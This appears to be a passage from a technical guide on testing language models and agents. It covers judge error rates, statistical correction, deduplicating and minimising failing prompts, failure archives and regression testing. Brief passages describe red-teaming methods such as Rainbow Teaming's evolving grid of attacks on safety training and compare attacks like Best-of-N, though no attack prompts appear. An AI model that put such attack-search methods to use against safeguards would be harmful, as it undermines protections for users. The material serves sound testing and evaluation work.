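How much a second judge helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the worked example, the first judge flags 95 real failures and raises 999 false alarms, so only 9 percent of its flags are real failures. If the second judge has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, requiring both to flag an output keeps 90 of the real failures and only 10 of the false alarms, which raises the share to 90 percent. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain and the share is only 15 percent.

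The audit suggests that safety judges share many mistakes. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels. On answers that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 percent. It would have stayed near its usual level if the judges' mistakes were independent. Combining the judges' scores didn't solve the problem.

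The voting rule also greatly affects the failure count. Among the requests with the most disagreement, Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed on 9.7 percent when a majority of the three judges had to fail an answer. The figure was 49.4 percent when one judge's objection was enough. Without human labels, neither figure can be treated as the true rate.

A person can estimate how many flags are real by checking a random sample. If someone reads 200 randomly chosen flags from the 1,094 in the worked example and finds 17 real failures, the share among all the flags is probably between 5 and 13 percent. Reading all 1,094 would take about 18 hours at a minute each and would also remove most of the false alarms from the saved collection. Finding failures the judge missed is much harder. Only 5 of the 98,906 passed outputs are failures, about 1 in 20,000, so a random sample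 of a few hundred would almost certainly contain none.

Audits can change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were real. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. If 22 percent of flags are real and the errors are independent, five flags give a 71 percent chance that at least one is real, though shared mistakes would lower that chance. As a third remedy, they kept only the 41 kinds of request that judges handled best, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70 percent. This makes the score more dependable, but it removes the requests that are harder to judge from the test.

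A tester who needs only the overall failure rate can correct for the judge's errors. The formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, written for failures, is

true rate = (p − a) / (c − a),

where p is the share of outputs flagged, a is the share of good outputs wrongly flagged and c is the share of failures caught. In the worked example this gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, the correct 0.1 percent.

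The tester has to estimate a and c from outputs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

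When failures are rare, the correction is much more sensitive to errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the tester in the worked example estimates that rate as 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected failure rate doubles to 0.2 percent. An estimate of 1.1 percent gives a negative failure rate. Measuring a 1 percent false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human-labelled good outputs, so for rare failures it is usually better to read the flagged outputs.

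A judge may also make different mistakes on different models, which can distort comparisons between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that had known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind because they underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 22 points behind under one judge and 33 under the other. A different correction, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

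Fiedler recommends reporting c − a, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, separately for each model. A value near zero means the judge can hardly tell good outputs from bad ones, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. For Gemma's biology answers, it was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. The same check applies to comparisons between old and new versions of a model. A change in writing style can alter the number of flags even if the number of failures stays the same, so the human labels need to include outputs from both versions.

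## Storing failure inputs: records, duplicates, minimisation and archives

In symbolic execution, a method of analysing ordinary programs, a counterexample cache stores mathematical problems that a tool has already solved. A tool such as KLEE treats each input as an unknown, x or y, and collects a constraint at every branch the program takes, such as x < 10. A solver then checks whether any values satisfy all the constraints at once. If some do, those values form an input that takes the program down that path. Solving is slow, so KLEE caches each set of constraints with its solution, or a note that it has none, and uses these results to answer later queries without the solver.

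Suppose the cache holds two results: {x < 10, x > 20} has no solution, and {x < 10, y = 8} has the solution x = 5, y = 8. KLEE can reuse them in three ways:

- A new set that contains an unsolvable set is also unsolvable. This settles {x < 10, x > 20, y = 3}.
- If a solved set contains the new one, the old solution still works. The values x = 5 and y = 8 satisfy {y = 8} by itself.
- If the new set contains a solved one, the old solution may still work, and KLEE checks by substituting it. It satisfies {x < 10, y = 8, x ≠ 3} but not {x < 10, y = 8, x ≠ 5}, which has to go to the solver.

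On a sample of standard Unix tools, the cache cut the average number of solver queries from 13,717 to 8,174. Together with a step that first removed irrelevant constraints, it cut them to 699. But KLEE only compares whole constraints. If it has cached {x < 10, x > 20} as unsolvable, it can't reuse that result for the stricter set {x < 5, x > 30}, because neither set contains the other. *Enhancing Reuse of Constraint Solutions to Improve Symbolic Execution* (2015) describes an extension that also recognises when one constraint implies another.

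A counterexample cache for an AI system holds inputs that have failed. Each stored prompt is evidence about one version of a model under particular settings, so the tester has to run it again after an update. KLEE doesn't need to recheck its entries, because they are mathematical facts and stay true. KLEE's rules about larger and smaller sets also don't apply to prompts, because adding or removing a sentence may stop a prompt from failing.

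### The record of one failure

The harness already logs the settings of every run. A stored failure also needs a verdict, a failure rate, the input's origin and a category. For a shop's agent that must never refund an order twice, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | "Hi there. I bought a kettle from you. It arrived broken. My order number is 48213371. My refund hasn't arrived. My bank can't see it either. Please look into this today. Thanks." |
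| Context | System prompt version 12; no earlier messages; a stub database that shows a £35 refund from the day before |
| Output | The agent looked up the order, called the refund tool for £35 and told the customer that the money was on its way |
| Oracle verdict | Failure: second successful refund for one order, according to a rule that reads the tool calls; a person agreed |
| Failure rate | 10 of 50 runs |
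| Model version | Exact model name, date of the runs, temperature 1 |
| Parent seed | Seed 112, "Where is my refund for order 48213371?", after a rewrite by a language model |
| Category | Duplicate refund |

The context is as necessary as the input, because paying a refund could be correct if the stub database held no earlier one. Storing the full output lets a tester apply a better oracle later without running the model again.

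With 10 failures in 50 runs, the true rate is probably between 10 and 34 percent. The 50 runs shouldn't include the one that first revealed the failure, since the fuzzer saved the input only because that run failed.

Recording the parent seed can reveal that forty failures all came from one question. Even AFL, which saves bare files, keeps this information in the names of its crash files. A guide to AFL++ hosted by Mintlify shows that each name contains a serial number, the signal the operating system used to stop the program, and the number of the parent file.

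### Finding duplicates

A fuzzer often finds the same failure more than once in slightly different forms, so testers group failures before counting them. For software crashes, they usually start from the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. The security blog argp (2014) describes a "fuzzy stack hash" that turns this list into a short identifier. For each of the top few functions, it combines the function's name, the name of the compiled file and the source line number without its last digit. Dropping that digit keeps the identifier the same if an edit moves the crash from line 1,425 to line 1,427.

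This grouping is fast but imprecise. *Semantic Crash Bucketing*, by van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, points out that hundreds of supposedly distinct crashes can still come from one bug. *Igor* reports that stack hashes and coverage comparisons also merge unrelated bugs.

Stack traces help testers tell faults apart because different faults tend to stop a program in different places. A model's wrong answer leaves no such trace, since a neural network runs through the same layers whether its answer is right or wrong. An agent's tool can still leave an ordinary stack trace if it crashes, but for other failures, testers have to compare the inputs and outputs or look at what fixes each failure.

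Exact matching is the deduplication method that takes the least compute. The tester hashes each input together with its context and drops any record whose hash is already in the store. This removes exact duplicates, but a fuzzer that rewords its inputs produces few of them.

An embedding model can catch rewordings by turning each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The tester then keeps one input from each group with similar lists. But similar inputs can expose different faults. "Can I return a kettle after 20 days?" and "Can I return a kettle after 40 days?" would probably have similar lists, although a wrong answer to the first refuses a valid refund and a wrong answer to the second grants an invalid one. Conversely, a complaint about a kettle and a query about a gift card could have very different lists but both trigger the duplicate refund.

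Distances are easier to define when a program has generated the inputs from known settings. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested a car-detection network on artificial road scenes that a program composed from 14 settings. To measure the distance between two scenes, they counted one point for each difference in the road or the car models, then added the straight-line distance between the remaining settings, such as car positions and brightness. In one experiment, they required stored failures to be at least 0.5 apart. Two scenes with the same road and cars in slightly different positions were 0.48 apart, so a store with this rule would keep only one of them. Finding each new failure took 55 seconds on average with the rule and 30 seconds without it.

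Grouping by cause is more useful to a developer, because one repair may fix a whole group. Van Tonder and colleagues make a small change to the program that imitates a fix, and assign the crashes that disappear to the same bug. A tester can try the same with an agent, for example by adding "check for an earlier refund first" to the system prompt. If this stops 60 of 80 stored failures, those 60 may share a cause. This evidence is weaker than it would be for a program, because new wording can affect unrelated behaviour. Each input also needs repeated runs before and after the change, since many failures are intermittent.

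It is quicker to have a language model read each failure and name the cause. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VERSE* on 1,354 failed agent runs, each with one fault they had inserted. The model listed about three suspected kinds of fault per run, including the right one in 98.7 percent of runs. Its first choice was right in only 62.0 percent, so sorting the failures by first choice would have misgrouped more than a third of them. It named the exact faulty step in 36.9 percent of runs.

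### Shrinking a failing prompt

Much of a failing input may be irrelevant to the failure. Minimisation removes those parts, which makes the cause easier to see. It also helps identify duplicates, since two long inputs may shrink to the same short one. *Igor* does this for crashes, shrinking each run before comparing it with the others.

Delta debugging is a standard method for shortening a failure input. It cuts the input into pieces, then tests each piece by itself and the input without each piece. Whenever a shorter version still fails, the search continues from that version. If none does, it cuts the pieces in half and tries again. It stops when removing any single remaining unit would make the failure disappear. For prompts, sentences are usually better units than characters, because splitting by character leaves partial words, which are rarely a fair test.

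Suppose the duplicate refund in the record needs only the fourth and fifth sentences, which give the order number and mention the missing refund. The search would go as follows:

| Sentences kept | Duplicate refund? |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | No |
| 5–8 | No |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8 | No |
| 3–8 | Yes |
| 3–4 and 7–8 | No |
| 3–6 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 5 or 6 alone | No |
| 4–6 | Yes |
| 4 and 6 | No |
| 4 and 5 | Yes |

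After testing 16 versions, the search ends with "My order number is 48213371. My refund hasn't arrived."

This would take 16 runs for a program that always behaves the same way. The agent, however, fails on the full message in only about 20 percent of runs, so a single run would usually not show the failure. If a version still fails 20 percent of the time, 14 runs have a 96 percent chance of showing at least one failure. But accepting a version if it fails at least once in 14 runs is too lenient, because a version that fails only 2 percent of the time would have a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The search could then end with a prompt that hardly ever fails.

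A stricter rule is to run each version 50 times and require at least five failures. A version with a 20 percent failure rate meets this requirement 98 percent of the time, and one with a 2 percent rate only 0.3 percent of the time. Testing the 16 versions of the eight-sentence message then takes up to 800 runs, though stopping each version at its fifth failure saves some of them. The final version also needs a fresh set of runs to measure its failure rate, because the search selected it partly for failing in the earlier ones.

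Deleting text can also change the right answer. The rule against second refunds applies whatever the message says, but a question about returning a kettle after 40 days has no definite answer once "after 40 days" is deleted. In such cases, the oracle has to evaluate each shortened version as a new question.

### Shrinking an agent's run

An agent's failure may depend on a long series of actions as well as on the user's message. Wang and colleagues built a system that improves an agent's prompts, tools and workflow, and part of it shortens failed runs. They studied this part on about 300 programming tasks, using recorded runs of an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. They counted each message, such as a model turn or a tool result, as one step.

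A second language model proposed which steps to keep. The software started from a clean copy of the task, replayed the recorded commands and edits from those steps, and then let the agent continue by itself. Wang and colleagues accepted a shorter version only if it failed exactly the same tests as the original run.

Acceptable shorter versions were found for 78.9 percent of 298 failed runs, and the median failed run shrank from 129 steps to 8. In one case, a run of 103 steps had failed 14 tests. The software rejected the first two proposals, with 8 and 12 steps, because they reproduced only 5 of those test failures. A different set of 12 steps reproduced all 14. If the software had accepted partial matches, the search could have drifted to a different failure.

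The eight remaining steps probably explain less of the failure than the reduction suggests. The agent kept running after the last of those steps, so it could repeat the mistake on its own, and if a task is too hard for the agent, it may fail the same tests from almost any starting point. Successful runs shrank even more, from a median of 127 steps to 4, presumably because the agent could redo the missing work. Starting the agent with none of the recorded steps would show how often it fails the same tests anyway.

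In the finished system, replays stop after the recorded commands, so the agent can't repeat the mistake. However, a shortened run may fail tests just because the work is incomplete. Another tool removes or replaces a single step and replays the rest, which tests more directly whether the failure depends on that step.

There is little evidence so far that shorter runs lead to better repairs. In one comparison, removing the minimiser and the associated diagnosis and record-keeping lowered the agent's accuracy on new tasks from 38.0 to 35.8 percent. The standard errors were 2.1 and 1.4 points, so chance could explain the difference.

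### Four ways to organise the store

AFL sorts its files into folders, and Hypothesis, a testing library for Python, keeps a database of failing examples. Dreossi and colleagues put the features of each failure into a table. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid that holds at most one input per cell.

| Design | What it keeps | Rule for a new failure |
|---|---|---|
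| AFL's folders | Passing inputs that showed new behaviour; crashes and hangs separately | Save it if its route has a transition that no earlier fault had |
| Hypothesis's database | Failing inputs for each test | Save it and try it first next time |
| Error table | The features of each failure | Add a row |
| Grid archive | One input for each combination of categories | Replace the current input in the cell if the judge prefers the new one |

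In AFL, a bug that the program can reach by several routes inflates the crash count at first, although the manual says this should taper off quickly. AFL doesn't normally mutate crashing files to make new inputs, but it has a separate "crash exploration" mode that starts from them and keeps only mutated files that still crash the program and take a different route.

AFL's queue of passing inputs depends on the program behaving consistently. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes a stability score, which measures how much of the program's recorded behaviour stays the same when the same input is run again. Most programs score 100 percent. When the score is very low, the fuzzer has difficulty telling the real effects of an edit from "phantom" ones. Language models can cause the same difficulty if a fuzzer decides that an output is new after only one run.

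A Hypothesis user states a property, for example that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and the library generates inputs that might break it. Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* explains that the library saves a failing input and retries it on the next run before generating new ones. A test in Debian's copy of the Ruby version checks that the database contains only the minimal failing example after a failure. According to alexwlchan's *Why does Hypothesis try the same example three times before failing?*, the first run finds the failure, the second checks that it isn't flaky and the third reports it. A single check suits a program that behaves consistently, but the duplicate refund would not recur on that check four times out of five, so it would look flaky.

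Hypothesis describes its database as "a cache that you never need to invalidate". The library may drop entries when the user upgrades it or changes the test, so an input that must run every time belongs in the test's own code. This is reasonable when the library can quickly find a lost failure again. If finding a failure took thousands of paid requests to a language model, the tester needs a permanent copy.

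The error table is more useful for looking for patterns. Each row describes one failed image. In an example from Dreossi and colleagues, one row records a Toyota in a tunnel, along with the background picture's number, the brightness and the car's position on the road.

Some columns are "explicit" features, which are the image generator's settings, such as brightness. Others are "implicit" features, which people supply to describe the picture, such as the environment. For features with no natural order, Dreossi and colleagues looked for the combinations that occurred most often. Among 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing it. They concluded that the network doesn't detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

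But the table contains only failures, so it can't show how often the network handled such scenes correctly. In a later experiment, about 1 percent of randomly generated scenes failed. At that rate, 13 failures among 1,300 similar scenes would be no worse than average, while 13 among 20 would be a serious weakness. Storing a count of passes for each combination would make it possible to calculate its failure rate.

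For numerical features, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures vary most. The first car's sideways position had the largest weight (0.74), followed by brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44). They concluded that the network is sensitive to these features, but they also described features with large weights as "don't cares", because the network fails whatever their values are. These two interpretations contradict each other, so the weights don't reliably show what causes the failures.

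When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the generator to the regions indicated by the table, it found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. However, a method that spread its samples more evenly found 287 without using the table. They also retrained the network on table-guided samples.

Samvelyan and colleagues' grid is designed to keep the stored failures varied. They mainly used it for attacks on models' safety training, but they also applied it to trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. The trivia grid has three axes: the topic, the question word and the length. One cell might hold a short "who" question about history. Each round works like this:

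1. Pick a stored question at random as the parent, and choose a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current question is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent once for each axis, so that it fits the destination.
3. Discard the new question if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Run the target model on it. A judge model compares the new question with the one already in the cell, and the more effective question stays. If the cell is empty, the new question takes it.

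The judge makes the comparison several times, with the order swapped, and the majority decides. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores because a score has a maximum and can't show improvement beyond it. For trivia, they also gave the judge answers from a larger model, which helped it determine whether the target was wrong.

Reusing stored questions worked better than writing each one from scratch. It raised the average quality score from 0.79 to 0.91 and the share of cells filled from 90 to 97 percent.

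The check on wording prevents one effective prompt from filling many cells, which can happen because the categories overlap. On the safety grid, it discarded about 24 percent of the rewrites. Without the check, the share of stored prompts that succeeded rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the prompts were much more alike. A measure of shared wording (maximum 1) rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

A prompt's place in the grid is also uncertain, because it is based on what the rewriting model was asked to produce, and the result is not checked. The replacement rule can also favour prompts that the judge overrates. In grids of cybersecurity prompts for four models, an automatic judge counted every stored prompt as a success, while human experts counted between 80 and 94 percent.

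Since each cell holds only one input, the grid can't show whether a weakness is common or rare. Replacing an input also deletes a failure that may return in a later version of the model. A tester who wants to rerun old failures should therefore copy each confirmed failure, with its full record, to a permanent list before the grid overwrites it.

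## Re-running stored failures on new versions

A regression test runs an old input on a new version of a program to check that a change hasn't broken anything or brought back an old fault. In ordinary software, recent changes cause most of the bugs that fuzzers find. Zhu and Böhme's *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) found that 77 percent of about 23,000 bug reports from OSS-Fuzz were regressions.

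For most ordinary programs, one run per stored input is enough, because the saved file either crashes the new version or doesn't. But a language model or an agent can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same input, even when nothing has changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to flaky tests in conventional software and notes that a developer who sees a failure may be unable to tell whether a real defect, chance or something in the environment caused it.

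### Checking a fix

In the example from the previous section, a shop's agent refunds the same order twice in about 20 percent of runs on one stored message. Suppose a developer adds an instruction to the system prompt, runs the message ten times and sees no failure. If the instruction had no effect, the chance of ten passes in a row would still be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 95 percent confidence, ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26 percent, so they don't show that the instruction worked. By the repeat-count formula given earlier, the developer needs 14 passes in a row to rule out a 20 percent failure rate at the same confidence.

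This calculation treats the old rate as exactly 20 percent, but the tester only measured it, as 10 failures in 50 runs. Fisher's exact test compares two measured rates. It assumes that the change made no difference and asks how often chance alone would put so few of the failures among the new version's runs. If there were F failures in total, the probability that exactly k of them came from the new version is

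P(k) = C(n_new, k) · C(n_old, F − k) / C(n_new + n_old, F),

where n_new and n_old are the numbers of runs and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up P(k) from zero to the observed number of failures gives the p-value. To look for a regression instead of a fix, the tester adds up from the observed number to the largest possible one.

| New version's result (old version: 10 failures in 50 runs) | p-value |
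|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 runs | 0.136 |
| 3 failures in 50 runs | 0.036 |
| 0 failures in 50 runs | 0.0006 |

A large p-value doesn't show that the two versions are equally good, because there may have been too few runs to detect a difference. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore proposes three verdicts for agent tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. It counts a regression only if the pass rate has dropped by more than a margin chosen in advance. It estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the drop. That is about right if the old version's pass rate is known to be 90 percent. If the tester has to measure both versions, the standard formula gives about 215 runs of each, and roughly twice as many if the pass rate is near 50 percent.

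Bhardwaj calculates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for agents that use $5 to $15 of computing per run. A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one. For example, a developer may want to test whether a fix has lowered the failure rate from 20 percent to an acceptable 5 percent. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The developer accepts the fix if the score reaches 18 and rejects it if the score falls to 0.105. These limits give about a 5 percent chance of accepting a useless fix and a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good one. The test can end after 17 runs if they all pass, or after two if both fail.

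In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78 percent. Bhardwaj, the tool's only author, tested three scenarios at an average of 3 cents per run, so the saving on expensive agents is still uncertain.

### Comparing thousands of inputs

Re-running stored failures can make an unchanged model look improved. Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 inputs once each, every input has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the fuzzer stores the 500 or so that fail. If the tester runs those 500 once more on the same model, only about 25 will fail, and about 95 percent will seem fixed. The tester therefore has to run the stored inputs again on both the old and new versions, and exclude the original fuzzing runs from the comparison.

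Testing each input separately also produces false alarms. With 5,000 stored inputs and the usual threshold of 0.05, chance could produce up to 250 apparent changes on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.00001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent. But this threshold is so strict that a drop from 10 failures in 50 runs to none (p = 0.0006) would not count as a change. Detecting a complete fix of a 20 percent failure rate would take about 80 runs of each input on each version, or 800,000 runs for all 5,000 inputs.

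The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and reports the first k inputs as changed. On average, no more than a share q of the reported changes should be false. With 5,000 inputs and q = 0.10, an input with a p-value of 0.0006 is reported if at least 30 inputs have p-values that low. The procedure suits a developer choosing which failures to investigate. Bonferroni is more suitable if a single confirmed regression would stop a release. Grouping duplicates first helps either method by reducing the number of tests.

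One test on the whole store is enough to check whether the new version is better overall. McNemar's test compares each input's results on the two versions and uses only the inputs whose results differ. Suppose 300 inputs fail on the old version and pass on the new one, while 240 do the opposite. If the versions were equally reliable, both kinds of change would be equally likely. The statistic (300 − 240)²/(300 + 240) is 6.67, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

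These results don't show that the 300 inputs are fixed or that the 240 are broken, because an input that fails 20 percent of the time on both versions has a 16 percent chance of appearing in each group. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gives a similar warning about McNemar's test, which it uses with a Bonferroni correction to compare coding agents. The test takes each outcome as given and doesn't measure how much results would vary between runs, so the study also repeated some of its runs.

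### Replaying an agent's run

An agent's failure may depend on what a tool returned on a particular day, which is hard to recreate later. Chawla and Koul (2026) present *Chronicle*, a tool that records an agent's run and replays it with changed code. The developer marks each point, called a boundary, where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. At each boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version in a record called an envelope. It labels envelopes by name and order, so the agent's second model call is agent[2].

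In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output and the agent never calls the model. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses which boundaries run new code, and Chronicle supplies the recorded outputs for the others.

In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares. The model passes 1,000 to the trading tool, which treats it as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The developer then caps the value of a trade. A cut-point test takes the model's mistaken call from the record, sends it to the new tool code and checks that the cap blocks the sale. A test that replaced every boundary with its recorded output couldn't check the repair, because the tool's code would never run.

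Chronicle stops the replay with an error if the new code reaches a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original did, and the developer has to record the run again. It doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order. It also can't control calls that the developer forgot to mark, so those run live.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded incidents, including a refund equal to the order number and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed on the original code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit. They also ran the full replays 20 times and found no differences.

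These tests used scripted stand-ins instead of language models, so their outputs couldn't vary. The 20 repetitions show that Chronicle plays back a recording consistently, but they aren't evidence about live models. Six successes out of six would also be weak evidence of general reliability, because even if the incidents had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a success rate as low as 61 percent. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, and claim only to have validated the mechanism.

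Their mutation study shows more about what one recording can test. They made 192 faulty versions of the repaired tools, each with one small change, and the cut-point tests detected 51. Another 31 changed only parts of the output that the tests don't check. No test based on these recordings could have detected the remaining 110, because the recorded input either didn't reach the changed code or led to the same decision. For example, changing "more than the cap" to "at least the cap" affects only a trade exactly at the cap. None of the undetected versions allowed the recorded action, but some might allow a slightly different one. A fuzzer could look for such actions by mutating the recorded tool call.

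To test a model update, the developer has to run the new model live at the point where the old one made its mistake, because the old model's recorded outputs can't show how the new one will behave. The developer also has to repeat the run enough times to compare failure rates. The recording keeps everything before the mistake the same. After that point, the new model may choose a different tool or ask a different question, and the recorded responses may no longer fit.

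### Inputs that the old version handled

Re-running only stored failures can't reveal inputs that used to pass and now fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies these cases, known as negative flips. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the benchmark's expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong.

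Sheng and Lu tested updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In five updates, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems they counted, and the new models failed on 10 to 17 of those. Each update therefore broke at least 8 percent of the old model's solutions. These counts come from one answer per model at temperature zero. Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli's argument that repeated sampling is more reliable.

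The old model's low confidence only partly explained the negative flips, and it explained less as the tasks became harder. Measures of how far the two models' outputs differed sometimes helped, but none worked best for every task and update. A regression store therefore needs a random sample of passing inputs as well as the passing inputs the old model was unsure about. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when the new version has extra classes, so after such an update it is worth re-running the images that passed before.

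DRFuzz, a fuzzer for neural networks, searches for new inputs that the old version of a network gets right and the new version gets wrong. This is narrower than TensorFuzz's comparison of a classifier with its compressed copy, which counted any disagreement, even if the copy was right and the original wrong. Identifying a regression requires knowing the correct label, so a mutation that changes the correct label, like the earlier 4 that became a 9, can make an improvement look like a regression.

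*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing two models that write Python code. The tool prompts each model ten times per task, runs unit tests on the results, and uses Pylint, which inspects code without running it, to find problems such as missing imports. When both models solve a task, the tool also runs each correct program five times and compares speed and memory use with a statistical test. The tasks came from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and from BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use common software libraries.

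The table shows how much the share of generated programs with each problem changed, in percentage points. A plus sign means the new model did worse.

| Update | Task set | Wrong code | Syntax errors | Missing imports or declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, further trained on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | −2.0 | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| | BigCodeBench | −3.4 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | +18.7 | +9.0 | −3.5 |
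| | BigCodeBench | −6.7 | +30.8 | −2.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | −4.2 | +0.1 | +10.7 |
| | BigCodeBench | +12.2 | +2.6 | +51.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval+ | −3.5 | −0.6 | −10.6 |
| | BigCodeBench | −11.4 | +0.3 | −28.3 |

These models are now old, but the results show how much the choice of tasks can matter. With GPT-4o, correctness improved on one set and fell on the other. The jump in missing imports is hard to interpret because a missing import normally stops a program, yet wrong code increased by only 12.2 points on BigCodeBench. Either many of the affected programs would have failed anyway, or the test environment supplied the imports.

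GPT-4o-mini's programs were slower on 80 percent of HumanEval+ tasks. The paper's abstract calls this an 80 percent degradation in execution time, but the figure doesn't measure how much slower the programs were.

ReCatcher has no significance test for correctness, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. An unreliable oracle can also reverse the direction of a small change. When Abbassi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the programs from the original CodeLlama and the version trained on Kotlin, it caught only 40 percent of the incorrect programs. Its judgments showed a 3-point fall in correctness, while the unit tests showed a 2-point rise.

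### Reusing an earlier proof search

For small image classifiers, a verifier can sometimes prove that a property has no counterexamples. A typical property is that changing each pixel of a given picture by up to ε never changes its label. Proving this can be slow, and the developer needs a new proof whenever the network's weights change. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present a tool called Olive, which reuses the search from the old network.

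The original search is a method called branch and bound. The networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input on unchanged otherwise. The verifier works as follows:

1. Calculate a cautious lower bound on how safely the network meets the property. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
2. If the bound is negative, check the counterexample that the calculation suggests. If the network really gets it wrong, the property is false and the search ends.
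3. If the counterexample isn't real, the bound was too cautious. Choose a neuron and split the problem into one case where its input is negative and one where it isn't.
4. Repeat the process for both cases.

The result is a tree of smaller and smaller cases. Olive starts the new search from the last cases in the old tree, which saves repeating the earlier splits. An earlier tool, Ivan, does this too, but Olive also gives priority to cases with more splits, where a negative bound is less likely to be a false alarm, and to cases with lower bounds. One version of Olive follows this order strictly, while another occasionally checks less promising cases, using the upper-confidence-bound rule described earlier for choosing seeds.

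The experiments covered 1,445 problems on 15 altered networks, all with fewer than 7,000 neurons. Olive was on average 1.7 to 7.5 times as fast as a new search on 13 of these networks, and about 15 and 35 times as fast on the other two. Its advantage over Ivan came mainly from problems with a counterexample, because the search can stop as soon as it finds one, while a proof that there is none has to cover every case in any order. Ivan and both versions of Olive each have identical results on two different networks with 3 percent of their weights removed, which may be a copying error.

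Reuse can also make verification much slower. On two of the networks for colour photographs, Olive was still 2 to 3 times as fast as a new search when 3 percent of the weights had been set to zero. At 7 percent it was about 8 to 14 times slower, and at 12 percent 33 to 50 times slower. But the two largest speedups came from digit classifiers with 12 percent of their weights set to zero, so the percentage at which reuse stops helping varies between networks. Olive also needs the new network to have the same structure as the old one.

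It makes sense to run any stored counterexample on the new network before starting either search. If the network still gets it wrong, one calculation is enough to show the failure, and neither search is needed.

### How stored failures age

Some failures are likely to remain after a model update because their cause is outside the model. For instance, the map-search tool that rejects long queries will reject them from any model. A failure that depends on a near tie between two tokens is less likely to remain, since even a small change to the weights could change which token the model picks. The store should therefore record the cause of each failure, if known.

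A store built from one model's failures also biases comparisons against that model. Suppose the old and new models each fail on 1 percent of all possible inputs, but on unrelated ones. If the failures are repeatable, the old model will fail on every input in the store and the new one on about 1 percent of them, although the two are equally reliable. A fair comparison needs inputs that don't depend on either model's failures, or a store built by fuzzing both models with the same budget.

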